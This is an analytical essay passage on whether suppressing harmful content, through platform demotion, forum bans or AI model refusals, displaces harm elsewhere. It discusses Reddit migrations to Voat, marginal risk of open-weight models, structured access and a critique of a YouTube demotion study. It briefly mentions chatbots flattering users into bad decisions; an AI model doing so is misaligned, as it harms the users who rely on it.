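| FatPeopleHate, ban (2015) | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening, ban (2018) | 3,727 | 36,051 |
| CringeAnarchy, quarantine (2018) | 5 | 30 |
| CringeAnarchy, ban (2019) | 369 | 2,048 |

Interactions on Voat rose by only 25 after Reddit quarantined CringeAnarchy and by 1,679 after Reddit banned it, though both were roughly sixfold increases. They also rose from 30 to 369 between those two periods, while the forum was quarantined but still open, so some people may have moved gradually. Ahmed considers the quarantine figures too small to support a comparison, and found that activity had begun to rise just before the ban.

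People who make demoted material, unlike those who watch it, can see their audience shrink, which gives them a reason to try other sites. Material that a platform removes altogether can reappear elsewhere, as the pandemic conspiracy video *Plandemic* did on the video site BitChute.

### What an AI provider loses when a user leaves

For AI models, the main concern behind this view is lost supervision. The provider of a hosted model can notice that someone keeps asking how to write ransomware, close the account and tell the police. If the same person gets tired of refusals and downloads an uncensored model, the provider can no longer see what they ask.

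Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a broader version of the argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The paper is about restrictions on access to AI models, especially open-weight ones, and countries that can't afford to train their own. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to use AI through informal channels or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Activity would then move from places where somebody can audit it to "ones where oversight is minimal".

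Gomes cites several pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models on ordinary computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their organisations prohibited.

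This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not how many do or what they would have done otherwise. The survey is also an awkward example of harm moving to less supervised places, because an employee who uses a prohibited chatbot escapes the employer's supervision, but the company that runs the chatbot can still see the requests.

The argument also contains a tension, since open-weight models are the hardest to supervise. Gomes accepts this and proposes letting the weights circulate but building checks into the chips that run them, though older chips would still lack those checks. Gomes also considers a more modest option, subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That would keep more people under supervision, although those determined to avoid it would still leave. Schemes that let verified security professionals use less restricted models follow similar reasoning,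 and they may also keep defenders who would otherwise go elsewhere after a refusal.

Whether the lost supervision outweighs the benefit of refusing depends on how good the supervision was. Suppose 100 people ask a hosted model to help them commit fraud. If the model helped them all, the provider's monitoring might stop 60, and 40 would succeed. If the model refuses them all, perhaps 70 give up and 30 succeed with another tool, so refusing is better. But if monitoring could stop 80, only 20 would succeed with the model's help, and refusing would be worse. In general, refusal backfires when more people succeed elsewhere than monitoring would have missed. It can backfire even when fewer succeed elsewhere, if an uncensored model lets them do more damage.

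The comparison somewhat understates the value of refusal, because a provider can refuse requests and still monitor users. A refusal doesn't close the account, and the refused request stays in the provider's records. The provider may therefore identify some of the 30 before they leave, though it can't see what they do afterwards. Partial answers and weaker models may keep people on the service for longer, much as the quarantine kept r/The_Donald's members on Reddit.

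Many of the effects in the ban studies involved groups, whose members organised their departure together, rebuilt old friendships and taught newcomers how to behave. Somebody who asks a model for help with a crime usually does so alone. The ban studies may therefore be a limited guide to AI, even though a refusal, like a ban, is more visible than a demoted video. For a person acting alone, the danger of moving comes more from a tool that never refuses than from new companions.

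## The view that content ranking is a poor guide to AI models

Most of the evidence for the first two views comes from sites that host videos, posts and forums. The third view is that people use AI models too differently for this evidence to be a good guide. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compared generative AI and social media feature by feature and concluded that they differ mostly in degree. But Appel was asking what regulators could learn about matters such as political bias and transparency. Displacement depends on a narrower set of features, and a difference in degree in those features may be enough to turn a spillover benefit into a rise in harm elsewhere.

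The table pairs a case from content ranking with one from AI for each of six differences. The last column gives the likely effect on the displacement ratio for AI, compared with the ratio for ranking.

| Content ranking | AI model | Displacement ratio for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A flat-earth video spreads because viewers post links to it | A fraudster gets a phishing email written for one victim | Higher |
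| A site plays a conspiracy video after a science video | Somebody asks for ransomware | Higher |
| A viewer never learns that the site demoted a video | A user reads a refusal | Higher |
| *Plandemic* is the same film on BitChute | A substitute model misses a software flaw that the first would have found | Lower |
| A false rumour needs thousands of readers | A poisoner needs one correct recipe | Little change, but a worse guide to harm |
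| A site can delete a video it once only demoted | Nobody can recall downloaded weights | Higher, and rising with each release |

### Private answers and deliberate requests

Demoting a video can reduce viewing on other services because viewers share what they see. Appel points out that a chatbot usually answers one person at a time and then waits for the next request, whereas social media keep serving material for as long as somebody stays. When a model refuses to write a phishing email, the refusal does not reduce the number of links shared on other sites. A developer can therefore usually hope for a ratio of zero at best.

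Most people who get harmful help from a model asked for that help. *Do Not Recommend?* (Gillespie, 2022) quotes Reddit's stated reason for quarantining communities, which is to stop people from seeing the content by accident. That reason hardly applies to requests for ransomware. In the earlier YouTube example, 900 of the 1,000 lost viewings were accidental, and the ratio was −0.08. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 suppressed requests to a model were deliberate, and that a third of the people who made them find another tool. If nobody would have shared the answers, the ratio is 0.3.

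However, some harmful outputs reach people who didn't seek them. For example, a chatbot may flatter a user into a bad decision or respond badly to someone in distress. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each. Every conversation began with a user disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the researchers then declined each recommendation of outside help until the chatbot stopped making them. Some chatbots kept recommending help for much longer than others, and flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

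Few people choose a chatbot for how it would handle such a conversation. If a developer makes its chatbot more persistent, some users may get annoyed and leave, but most have no reason to look for one that gives up sooner. So the displacement ratio should be close to zero, and the studies of accidental viewing may be a reasonable guide after all. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025) add that harms of this kind probably grow with the number of people exposed. A developer that relaxes its safeguards would then add to the total harm even if a rival had already relaxed its own.

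### Refusals that people notice

Gillespie says that platforms demote content quietly. YouTube announced its 2019 policy in a post about improving recommendations, alongside measures against misleading titles and repetitive suggestions. Reddit was more open about its quarantines, but people outside a quarantined community still might not know why its posts had stopped appearing.

A refusal is much harder to miss. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. But one case involving a state agency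 with hundreds of staff is weak evidence about ordinary users, and this agency would probably have continued even if ChatGPT had quietly given it a poor plan.

Appel doubts that AI moderation is usually more visible than moderation on social networks. When a social network deletes a post, its author can see that it is gone. But developers train models to leave out dangerous information, and someone who receives a fluent answer may not notice what is missing. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) calls this "passive" moderation. In "active" moderation, the chatbot openly declines to answer, as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini did with some election questions in July 2024.

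Only active moderation should increase the displacement ratio much, so a developer could reduce displacement by hiding what it suppresses. But people with legitimate purposes would then not know that their answers were incomplete. Hiding the suppression would also work badly against anyone who asks two models the same question and compares the answers.

### Weaker substitutes and lone users

Anyone who tracks down a demoted video gets exactly what they were looking for, but someone refused by one AI model may have to settle for a weaker one. Some of these people will fail and give up, which lowers the displacement ratio, and others will succeed but do less damage. How much this helps depends on the task, since almost any model can write a threatening letter, while finding a flaw in well-tested software takes a capable one.

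People can also use more than one model. Williams and colleagues warn that models with different strengths may enable more harm together than either would alone. An attacker could ask an uncensored model for the parts of a job that a stronger hosted model refuses, and ask the hosted model for the parts that look innocent. The user behind the Takaichi campaign did something similar: they planned it without ChatGPT, then returned for help with the paperwork. OpenAI learned from those later requests that the campaign had gone ahead, so a provider doesn't necessarily lose track of a user who takes one task elsewhere.

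The campaign also shows why the number of moved uses can be a poor measure of harm. Counting it as one suppressed plan and one campaign that went ahead anyway gives a displacement ratio of 1, but OpenAI found almost no audience for it. By 28 November, none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI identified had more than four views, and its most popular image on the Japanese art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably didn't find everything, but there is little sign that the campaign influenced anyone.

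A count can mislead just as badly in the other direction when one person can do the harm alone. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Of these, 999 are curious, and one has a laboratory and wants to kill people. If the model refuses them all and only the person with the laboratory finds another model that is just as good, the displacement ratio is 0.001, yet all the harm has moved. Developers take this possibility seriously. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

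### Measuring danger against what people could already use

If people can get the same help elsewhere, it seems wrong to blame a model for all the harm they do with it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is how much they add to the danger from hosted models and older technology such as web search. A model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia adds very little.

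Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates how much of that harm already happens without open-weight models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of additional harm, considers how easily society could defend against it, and sets out the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had incomplete analyses.

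They also reached opposite conclusions on two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long faked such pictures with Photoshop, but open-weight image models let non-experts make them of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone.

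The judgement about security flaws dates from February 2024 and should not be applied to current models. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so estimates of it need regular updating.

Marginal risk depends on displacement. If d is the displacement ratio and k is, as before, the harm done by each moved use, suppression prevents 1 − dk units of harm for every use it stops. Offering the output again adds the same amount, provided the people who left would come back. With d at 0.3 and k at 1, the marginal risk is 0.7 units. If d and k are both 1, the marginal risk is zero and the safeguard prevents no net harm.

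Some developers use this reasoning to decide how strict to be. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 companies with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to how risky their models are compared with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

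For misuse, the argument works only if potential misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A person may use the best-known chatbot without knowing that a less famous one would help with a crime. In that case d is well below 1, and relaxing the famous chatbot's safeguards would do real damage.

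A new model's apparent risk also depends on whether its developer compares it with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The second comparison can make every release look safe while the total danger grows, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns. If each of ten successive models adds five per cent to the risk from those before it, together they raise the risk by 63 per cent. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline regulator would let one company lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers do not share a common baseline, which makes a gradual increase in risk harder to notice.

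### The case for keeping models hosted

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so each release permanently adds to the alternatives people can use when another model later refuses a request. Copies of a deleted video also survive, but their content stays the same, whereas people can retrain a copied model for purposes its developer never considered.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, therefore argues that developers should let people use powerful models without giving them a copy. A model's weights are information that anyone can copy, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it.

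Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. With its early GPT-3 models, for instance, OpenAI allowed uses such as extracting keywords, prohibited uses such as spam, and reviewed sensitive uses case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing those limits or building a version without them.

Withholding part of a released model gives much less control. Microsoft researchers who built the chatbot DialoGPT worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users could find replacement code online. Shevlane argues that practical knowledge of this kind has no "sweet spot", because people who know enough to use a model for good purposes also know enough to misuse it.

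Structured access should reduce displacement because it prevents new copies from becoming substitutes and, like the schemes for verified security professionals, can keep legitimate users from leaving. But one developer's restraint achieves little if another releases an equally capable model. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its safety framework, quoted by Williams and colleagues, that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

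Hosting also does not guarantee good supervision. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a provider may struggle to tell an attacker looking for a security flaw from an engineer checking their own company's software.

Another objection is that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open-weight models is that developers no longer decide alone what a model may do. This objection also matters for displacement, because users who think a company's rules are arbitrary have a reason to leave. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Releasing the weights lets anyone use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and people who already have money, data or legal authority may benefit most. Shevlane compares this to selling handcuffs to everyone, which would not give everyone the power to arrest people.

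### Outputs made to be shared

The comparison with content ranking holds up better when people use a model to make something for others to see. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe the traditional way to make a sexual deepfake as four steps: find a suitable tool, obtain pictures of the victim, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere. A model's refusal interferes with the third step. The fourth usually takes place on a platform, where demotion or removal can limit the audience in the same way as for any other post. (On X, the chatbot Grok combined the last two steps by posting the images it made in public.)

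Propaganda depends even more on distribution. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some AI-written posts in a Russian influence operation received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. It attributed the difference mainly to how popular the accounts that posted them were. If so, refusing to write the posts probably does less good than demoting the accounts, and evidence from YouTube and Reddit is directly relevant.

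That evidence has limits for deepfakes, however. Kapoor and colleagues expect abusers to keep sharing these images on smaller, anonymous or encrypted services even if the big platforms act. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new American regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make these images. Some abusers also use the images for blackmail, and changing a platform's rankings would not stop them from sending an image to the victim alone.

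## Did YouTube's change reduce sharing on Twitter and Reddit?

Most of the evidence that demoting videos on one platform also reduces sharing on others comes from a single study. Buntain and colleagues counted links to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit for about four months before and four months after YouTube announced its 2019 change. Links to conspiracy videos that YouTube had been recommending became much rarer on both platforms, but there are good reasons to doubt that YouTube's change caused the whole drop.

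### What happened to recommendations on YouTube

Outsiders have to infer which videos YouTube demoted by tracking what the site recommends. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, did this every day from October 2018 to February 2020. For the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels, they recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube lined up to play next. They then used a classifier to estimate how likely each of the day's 1,000 most recommended videos was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, tags, transcript and comments. In a check by hand, 78 per cent of the videos the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86 per cent of all the conspiratorial videos.

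At the end of 2018, almost ten per cent of the recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The proportion began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached three per cent around the start of June. But Faddoul and colleagues also used a measure that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos. By that measure, the proportion rose again after May, and by early 2020 it was only 40 per cent below its level at the time of the announcement. They suggest that video makers may have learned to get around the system, or that YouTube may have replaced manual checks with automatic ones or relaxed its criteria.

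YouTube also treated some channels very differently from others. Ten channels that had received over a fifth of all conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 received less than 0.5 per cent of them afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5 per cent to 25 per cent. YouTube rarely recommended videos about a flat earth or miracle cures, which it had named in its announcement, but it still often recommended videos about QAnon, ancient aliens and the end of the world.

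YouTube also reported a large drop, telling Tubefilter (2019) that over 30 changes since January 2019 had led to an average 70 per cent fall in the time people spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. A magazine article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council reports that YouTube won't release the data behind this figure. The article also quotes commenters who complained that conspiracy videos had become hard to find, so some people noticed the demotion.

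Nicolas Suzor, of Queensland University of Technology, looked at far-right and "alternative" political channels instead. Buntain and colleagues report Suzor's finding that, in a large sample of videos, these channels' share of recommendations fell from 7.8 per cent in the first two weeks of February 2019 to 0.4 per cent in the two weeks after 15 February.

### The data and the four groups of videos

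Buntain and colleagues collected 827 million tweets and 79 million Reddit submissions (the posts that start a thread, without the comments) from 1 October 2018 to 31 May 2019. The tweets came from Twitter's free public sample, which covers about one per cent of the total. After expanding shortened web addresses, the researchers had 3.7 million links to YouTube from Twitter and 4.4 million from Reddit. They counted the daily links to four groups of videos:

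- Conspiracy-labelled videos. These are the 6,752 videos that Faddoul and colleagues' classifier flagged, so there is direct evidence that YouTube came to recommend them less.
- "Alternative influence" videos. Rebecca Lewis, in a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, had identified a network of political channels that present themselves as an alternative to the established media. Buntain and colleagues found 40,764 videos from 69 of them. Suzor's figures suggest that YouTube demoted these too.
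- Videos from conspiracy channels. This larger group comes from channels that specialise in conspiracy theories, and it includes milder videos that YouTube may never have demoted.
- Mainstream news videos. YouTube had no reason to demote these, so they serve as the comparison group.

### The equation

For each group and platform, Buntain and colleagues fitted

ln(gₜ + 1) = β₁ ln(vₜ + 1) + β₂ ln(gₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₃Tₜ + β₄dₜ

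Here gₜ is the number of links to the group on day t, and vₜ is the number of links to any YouTube video that day. The logarithms turn the effects into percentages, and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero on a day without links. The four terms do the following:

- β₁ allows for the total number of YouTube links, so that a busy day doesn't look like a surge of interest in one group.
- β₂ allows for the carry-over from the day before, since a video that many people shared yesterday is likely to get more links today.
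- β₃ is the level change. Tₜ is 0 until 24 January 2019 and 1 afterwards.
- β₄ is the slope after the announcement. dₜ is 0 until 25 January and then counts the days, reaching 126 on 31 May.

YouTube was introducing the change gradually, so Buntain and colleagues expected sharing of the demoted videos to decline as the change spread, with no sudden jump.

| Coefficient | Twitter, level | Twitter, slope | Reddit, level | Reddit, slope |
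|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy-labelled | +0.125 | −0.0079* | +0.059 | −0.0059* |
| Alternative influence | +0.078 | −0.0036* | +0.124 | −0.0033* |
| Conspiracy channels | +0.047 | −0.0003 | +0.163* | −0.0008 |
| Mainstream news | −0.051 | +0.0023* | +0.097* | +0.0012* |

An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the five per cent level. Links to conspiracy-labelled videos fell by 0.79 per cent a day on Twitter and 0.59 per cent on Reddit, and links to alternative influence videos fell by a little over 0.3 per cent on both. Links to mainstream news rose on both platforms.

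However, Reddit links to conspiracy channels rose by about 16 per cent. Buntain and colleagues offer two explanations. The channels may have adapted to YouTube's rules by making milder videos and withdrawing others. Many of the conspiracy-labelled videos had indeed been deleted or made private by the time the researchers collected the channels' output. Alternatively, YouTube may have filled the gaps in its recommendations with milder videos from the same channels, in which case the audience would have moved from one conspiracy video to another without leaving the site.

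However, neither explanation fits the timing very well, because a gradual change to a small set of videos shouldn't produce an immediate jump. Links to mainstream news videos on Reddit also jumped, by about ten per cent, and the difference between the two jumps is within the margin of error. Something may have increased the sharing of both kinds of video on Reddit around that time.

### How far sharing fell

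With links falling by 0.79 per cent a day, the direct effect by 31 May is 126 × 0.0079, or about 1.0 on the logarithmic scale. This means 63 per cent fewer links than if the slope had been zero.

The carry-over makes the fall larger. On Twitter, β₂ for the conspiracy-labelled videos was 0.40, so 40 per cent of one day's shortfall carries over to the next day, 16 per cent to the day after that, and so on. The total effect is 1 / (1 − 0.40), or 1.67, times the direct effect, which makes the daily fall about 1.3 per cent and the shortfall on 31 May 81 per cent.

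| Links to conspiracy-labelled videos | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May, direct effect of the slope only | −63% | −52% |
| 31 May, with carry-over | −81% | −76% |
| Average since the announcement, with carry-over and the level change | −39% | −40% |
| Change in their average share of all YouTube links | −21% | −41% |

The third and fourth rows both cover the whole period after the announcement, so they make the fairest comparison. They are almost identical for Reddit, but for Twitter the equation implies a drop nearly twice as large as the actual drop in the videos' share of YouTube links.

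The reason is probably the end of automatic sharing to Twitter on 1 February. The average share of tweets with a YouTube link was 34 per cent lower after the announcement. Links to conspiracy-labelled videos would also have had to fall by about a third to remain the same proportion of all YouTube links. But the coefficients for volume (0.23) and carry-over (0.40) imply a fall of only about 15 per cent, and the equation attributes the rest to the period after the announcement. If the makers of conspiracy videos relied on automatic sharing as much as everyone else, 21 per cent is the better estimate for Twitter.

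The end of automatic sharing can't explain the whole result. It happened on a single day, one week after the announcement, so it should have caused a sudden drop on Twitter, but the estimated level change there is slightly upward. It also had no direct effect on Reddit, where the videos' share fell further.

The decline in sharing of alternative influence videos looks much smaller in the averages than in the slopes. Their average share of YouTube links was only five per cent lower on Twitter after the announcement, and 19 per cent lower on Reddit. Most of the decline came in the second half of May, so a straight line fitted to the whole period makes a late drop look steady.

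### Other explanations for the decline

A trend that starts in January is consistent with a gradual rollout, but also with anything else that changed gradually over the same four months. Buntain and colleagues mention that the public may have been losing interest in this material, citing work by Munger and Phillips suggesting that interest in far-right videos on YouTube peaked in 2017. Twitter and Reddit may also have been suppressing some of the same links, although it would be a coincidence if both had started at the same time.

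The timing of the declines is mixed evidence that recommendations drive sharing. Links to conspiracy-labelled videos declined in April, when Faddoul and colleagues saw recommendations for them start to fall steadily, as one would expect if recommendations drive sharing. But recommendations for alternative influence videos collapsed in mid-February, and sharing of those videos did not decline until May. A three-month delay is hard to explain if most people share what they have just watched.

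The May decline may instead have been caused by YouTube's ban on videos glorifying Nazi ideology. YouTube announced the ban on 5 June but may have started deleting such videos a little earlier. But when Buntain and colleagues checked in July, only 7.7 per cent of the alternative influence videos were gone. That seems too few to explain the decline, unless the missing videos had been unusually popular.

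The mainstream news group was meant to show any general change in how people share YouTube videos, but YouTube was probably helping that group. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes a couple of years of work to "raise authoritative voices" while reducing borderline content. In a June 2019 statement reproduced by Nieman Lab, YouTube promised to show viewers of borderline videos more from top news channels, building on its 2018 changes to news. The promise came just after the study period, but the 2018 changes came before it. Fox News, which is in the comparison group, was also one of the five channels that gained recommendations for conspiracy videos.

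This doesn't alter the slopes for the other groups, because Buntain and colleagues fitted a separate equation for each. But it makes the rise in news links weak evidence against a general decline, since extra recommendations for news could have hidden one. Buntain and colleagues reply that a general decline should also have reduced links to conspiracy channels, which showed no downward trend.

In the first version of the study, from March 2020, Buntain and colleagues used a cleaner comparison group of 774 videos from Reddit's makeup forums. These videos are unlikely to have replaced conspiracy videos in anyone's recommendations. The number of links to them did not change significantly on Twitter or Reddit. This is evidence that people weren't losing interest in YouTube videos generally, but the estimates are rough because the group is so small.

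### The missing earlier trend

Buntain and colleagues' equation leaves out the usual term for the trend before the change. Apart from changes in volume and the carry-over, it treats sharing before the announcement as flat, so β₄ is the slope after 25 January, regardless of the slope before that date.

Suppose links to a group of videos had been falling by one per cent a day since October, and the announcement made no difference. The standard equation would show a trend change of zero. Without the extra term, the decline would appear to have started with the announcement.

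The level changes suggest that sharing had not been falling steadily since October. If it had, by 25 January it would have been far below its average for the previous months, and β₃ would be large and negative. For the conspiracy-labelled videos, β₃ is slightly positive on both platforms.

A temporary rise that would have faded on its own is harder to rule out. Recommendations of conspiracy videos peaked at the end of 2018. According to *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019), YouTube announced its change one day after BuzzFeed published a long article about YouTube's recommendations leading viewers to extreme material. Companies often act when a problem is unusually bad, because that is when people notice it. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, as interest in the conspiracy theories of late 2018 wore off.

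A simple check would be to pretend the announcement came on 1 December 2018, fit the equation to the data up to 24 January, and see whether a downward slope appears. If it did, the slope after the real announcement would be much weaker evidence of an effect. Buntain and colleagues have published their time series, so anyone could do this. Another check would be to add the missing trend to the equation and see how much of the 0.79 per cent remains.

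The equation also has no constant term, which makes its high R² (the proportion of variation a model explains) misleading. The models for conspiracy-labelled videos have an R² of 0.97 on Twitter and 0.985 on Reddit. But statistical software usually measures variation from zero instead of from the average when an equation has no constant, so even a model that predicted little more than the average number of links would have a very high R².

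### A list built from recommendations

A more serious problem is how videos got onto the conspiracy list. Faddoul and colleagues could flag a video only if it was among the 1,000 most recommended on some day between October 2018 and February 2020. YouTube recommended far more conspiracy videos at the end of 2018 than in the following spring, so the list probably contains many videos whose popularity peaked before the announcement. People usually share a video soon after it appears and then lose interest. If the list is weighted towards older videos, people would have posted fewer links to them over time even if YouTube had changed nothing.

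YouTube's change makes this worse. If YouTube demoted a new conspiracy video as soon as it appeared in April 2019, the video would never have been on the list, however often people shared it on Twitter.

In an invented example, conspiracy channels upload ten new videos every week, and Twitter users post 100 links to each in its first week and none later. Before the change, YouTube recommends eight of the ten widely enough to get them onto the list. After the change, it recommends only four that widely. Links to videos on the list fall from 800 a week to 400, although Twitter users still share 1,000 links to conspiracy videos every week.

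This would also explain why sharing fell in April, when recommendations did. In the example, the two have to fall together because the recommendations determine which links the researchers count. The shared timing is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than it appears.

Other ways of choosing conspiracy videos produced no downward trend. In the first version of the study, the conspiracy group was 2,070 videos from popular posts in three of Reddit's conspiracy forums. Links to these videos jumped by about 27 per cent on Twitter after the announcement and did not change significantly on Reddit.

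| How videos got into the conspiracy group | Daily slope, Twitter | Daily slope, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommended them and the classifier flagged them | −0.79% | −0.59% |
| A conspiracy channel posted them | −0.03% | −0.08% |
| They were popular in Reddit's conspiracy forums | −0.01% | +0.07% |

Only the slopes in the first row are statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that the second and third groups probably contain many videos that YouTube left alone, which could easily hide a real effect on the demoted ones. There is direct evidence of demotion only for the first group. When Buntain and colleagues checked 30 of the videos from Reddit's forums by hand, 27 per cent weren't promoting a conspiracy theory. One video in that group was an excerpt from the Golden Globes in which the hosts mentioned vaccination. YouTube also kept recommending Zohar StarGate Ancient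 Discoveries, one of the conspiracy channels, throughout the period that Faddoul and colleagues studied.

Buntain and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the list of conspiracy-labelled videos. They argue that wrongly labelled videos would dilute the measured effect, so the true effect is probably larger than their estimate. As a test, they fitted the equation to YouTube's recommendations of these videos, then fitted it again without 28 videos from mainstream media organisations. The slope steepened slightly, from −0.000916 to −0.000937. But this reasoning applies only to random errors. If the list included too many videos from before the announcement, the estimate would exaggerate the effect, and removing a few news videos wouldn't correct that.

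Sharing may also have fallen too much for the drop in recommendations to be the only cause. With the carry-over included, that equation implies that YouTube was recommending the videos about 64 per cent less often by 31 May, while links to them had fallen by 81 per cent on Twitter and 76 per cent on Reddit. If fewer recommendations were the only cause, sharing should probably have fallen by less than recommendations did, because people also find videos through searches, subscriptions and friends. The larger fall would make sense if people were also sharing the videos less as they aged, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove this.

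This problem mostly doesn't affect the alternative influence group, because its videos came from a list of channels that Lewis published before the change. Sharing of those videos also fell on both platforms, which gives some support for a spillover benefit. But in this group, sharing fell three months after recommendations did.

### Shares are not views

Buntain and colleagues say the biggest concern about their work is probably that they counted links, not views. YouTube, Twitter and Reddit keep detailed viewing data to themselves. A video with half as many links could still have as many viewers as before if the remaining links came from accounts with large followings.

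Links and views can also change by different amounts because most viewers never post links. A small group of enthusiasts may post most of the links to conspiracy videos. They probably subscribe to the channels, so YouTube might still recommend the videos to them. If so, demotion could greatly reduce casual viewing while leaving the number of links almost unchanged. The study could therefore miss a real benefit as well as report a false one.

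Twitter's public sample tends to miss less popular material, so Buntain and colleagues accept that their Twitter results may hold only for popular videos. Their evidence also comes mainly from the United States, where YouTube began the rollout and where most of Reddit's users live.

### Videos that left YouTube

The study tracks links to YouTube, so it can't detect a move to another video site. Suppose the maker of a demoted video uploads it to BitChute, a site with little moderation, and 100 people who would have tweeted the YouTube link tweet the BitChute link instead. The researchers would record 100 fewer links and count this as a fall in sharing on Twitter, even though Twitter users would be sharing the same video as often as before.

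Makers of conspiracy videos had financial reasons to send their audience to other sites. Ballard (2022) found in *Conspiracy Brokers* that conspiracy channels were more than twice as likely as mainstream channels to earn money outside YouTube. Of the channels that YouTube had barred from earning advertising revenue, 53 per cent linked to other sites where supporters could pay them. These figures suggest that many channels could survive a drop in advertising income, so demotion may be less likely to discourage people from making the videos. They don't show whether the 2019 change prompted anyone to leave YouTube.

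The study also leaves out Facebook, where many people share videos in private groups, as well as messaging apps and smaller forums. OILab's *4chan's YouTube* followed links to YouTube from Nazi threads on 4chan, a largely anonymous message board. Sharing on any of these platforms could have risen without affecting the figures for Twitter and Reddit. Buntain and colleagues doubt that demotion affects small anonymous communities whose members already believe in conspiracies.

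They did track links to another video site in one case, to show what deletion can do. *Plandemic*, a film with false claims about vaccines and COVID-19, began to spread on Twitter on 4 May 2020. Links to the original YouTube video peaked on 6 May and fell to zero after YouTube removed it. But people kept uploading new copies to YouTube and sharing them for the rest of the month, and others shared the film from BitChute. Facebook deleted it too, and the deletions fit the film's story of a whistleblower whom powerful people wanted to silence.

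Buntain and colleagues suggest that if YouTube had demoted the film instead, many of the copies might never have been made and the film might not have moved to BitChute. This is plausible but hard to test with one film. *Plandemic* was already spreading quickly when YouTube acted, and people were sharing it on social media, where a change in YouTube's recommendations would have had little immediate effect. The original would also have stayed online, so a fair test would compare the copies' total views with the unknown number of views the original would have gained.

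### Later research

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of Twitter and Reddit before and after the change. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023) describes a later study with better data on viewing, which monitored what 1,181 people watched on YouTube. Only six per cent watched extremist videos, and most of those had deliberately subscribed to extremist channels. But the monitoring began after 2019, so it can't show whether YouTube's change caused this pattern or whether casual viewers had always been rare.

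YouTube still helped spread conspiracy theories after the change. According to Tech Policy Press's *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem*, YouTube was still a major host of QAnon material in 2020 and removed many of the channels only later that year. Even when a site recommends a video less, people on other platforms can still share links to it. YouTube extended the change to all its markets by March 2021 and aimed to keep borderline videos below 0.5 per cent of the views that come from recommendations outside a viewer's subscriptions. That goal does not cover views that come from links on other platforms.

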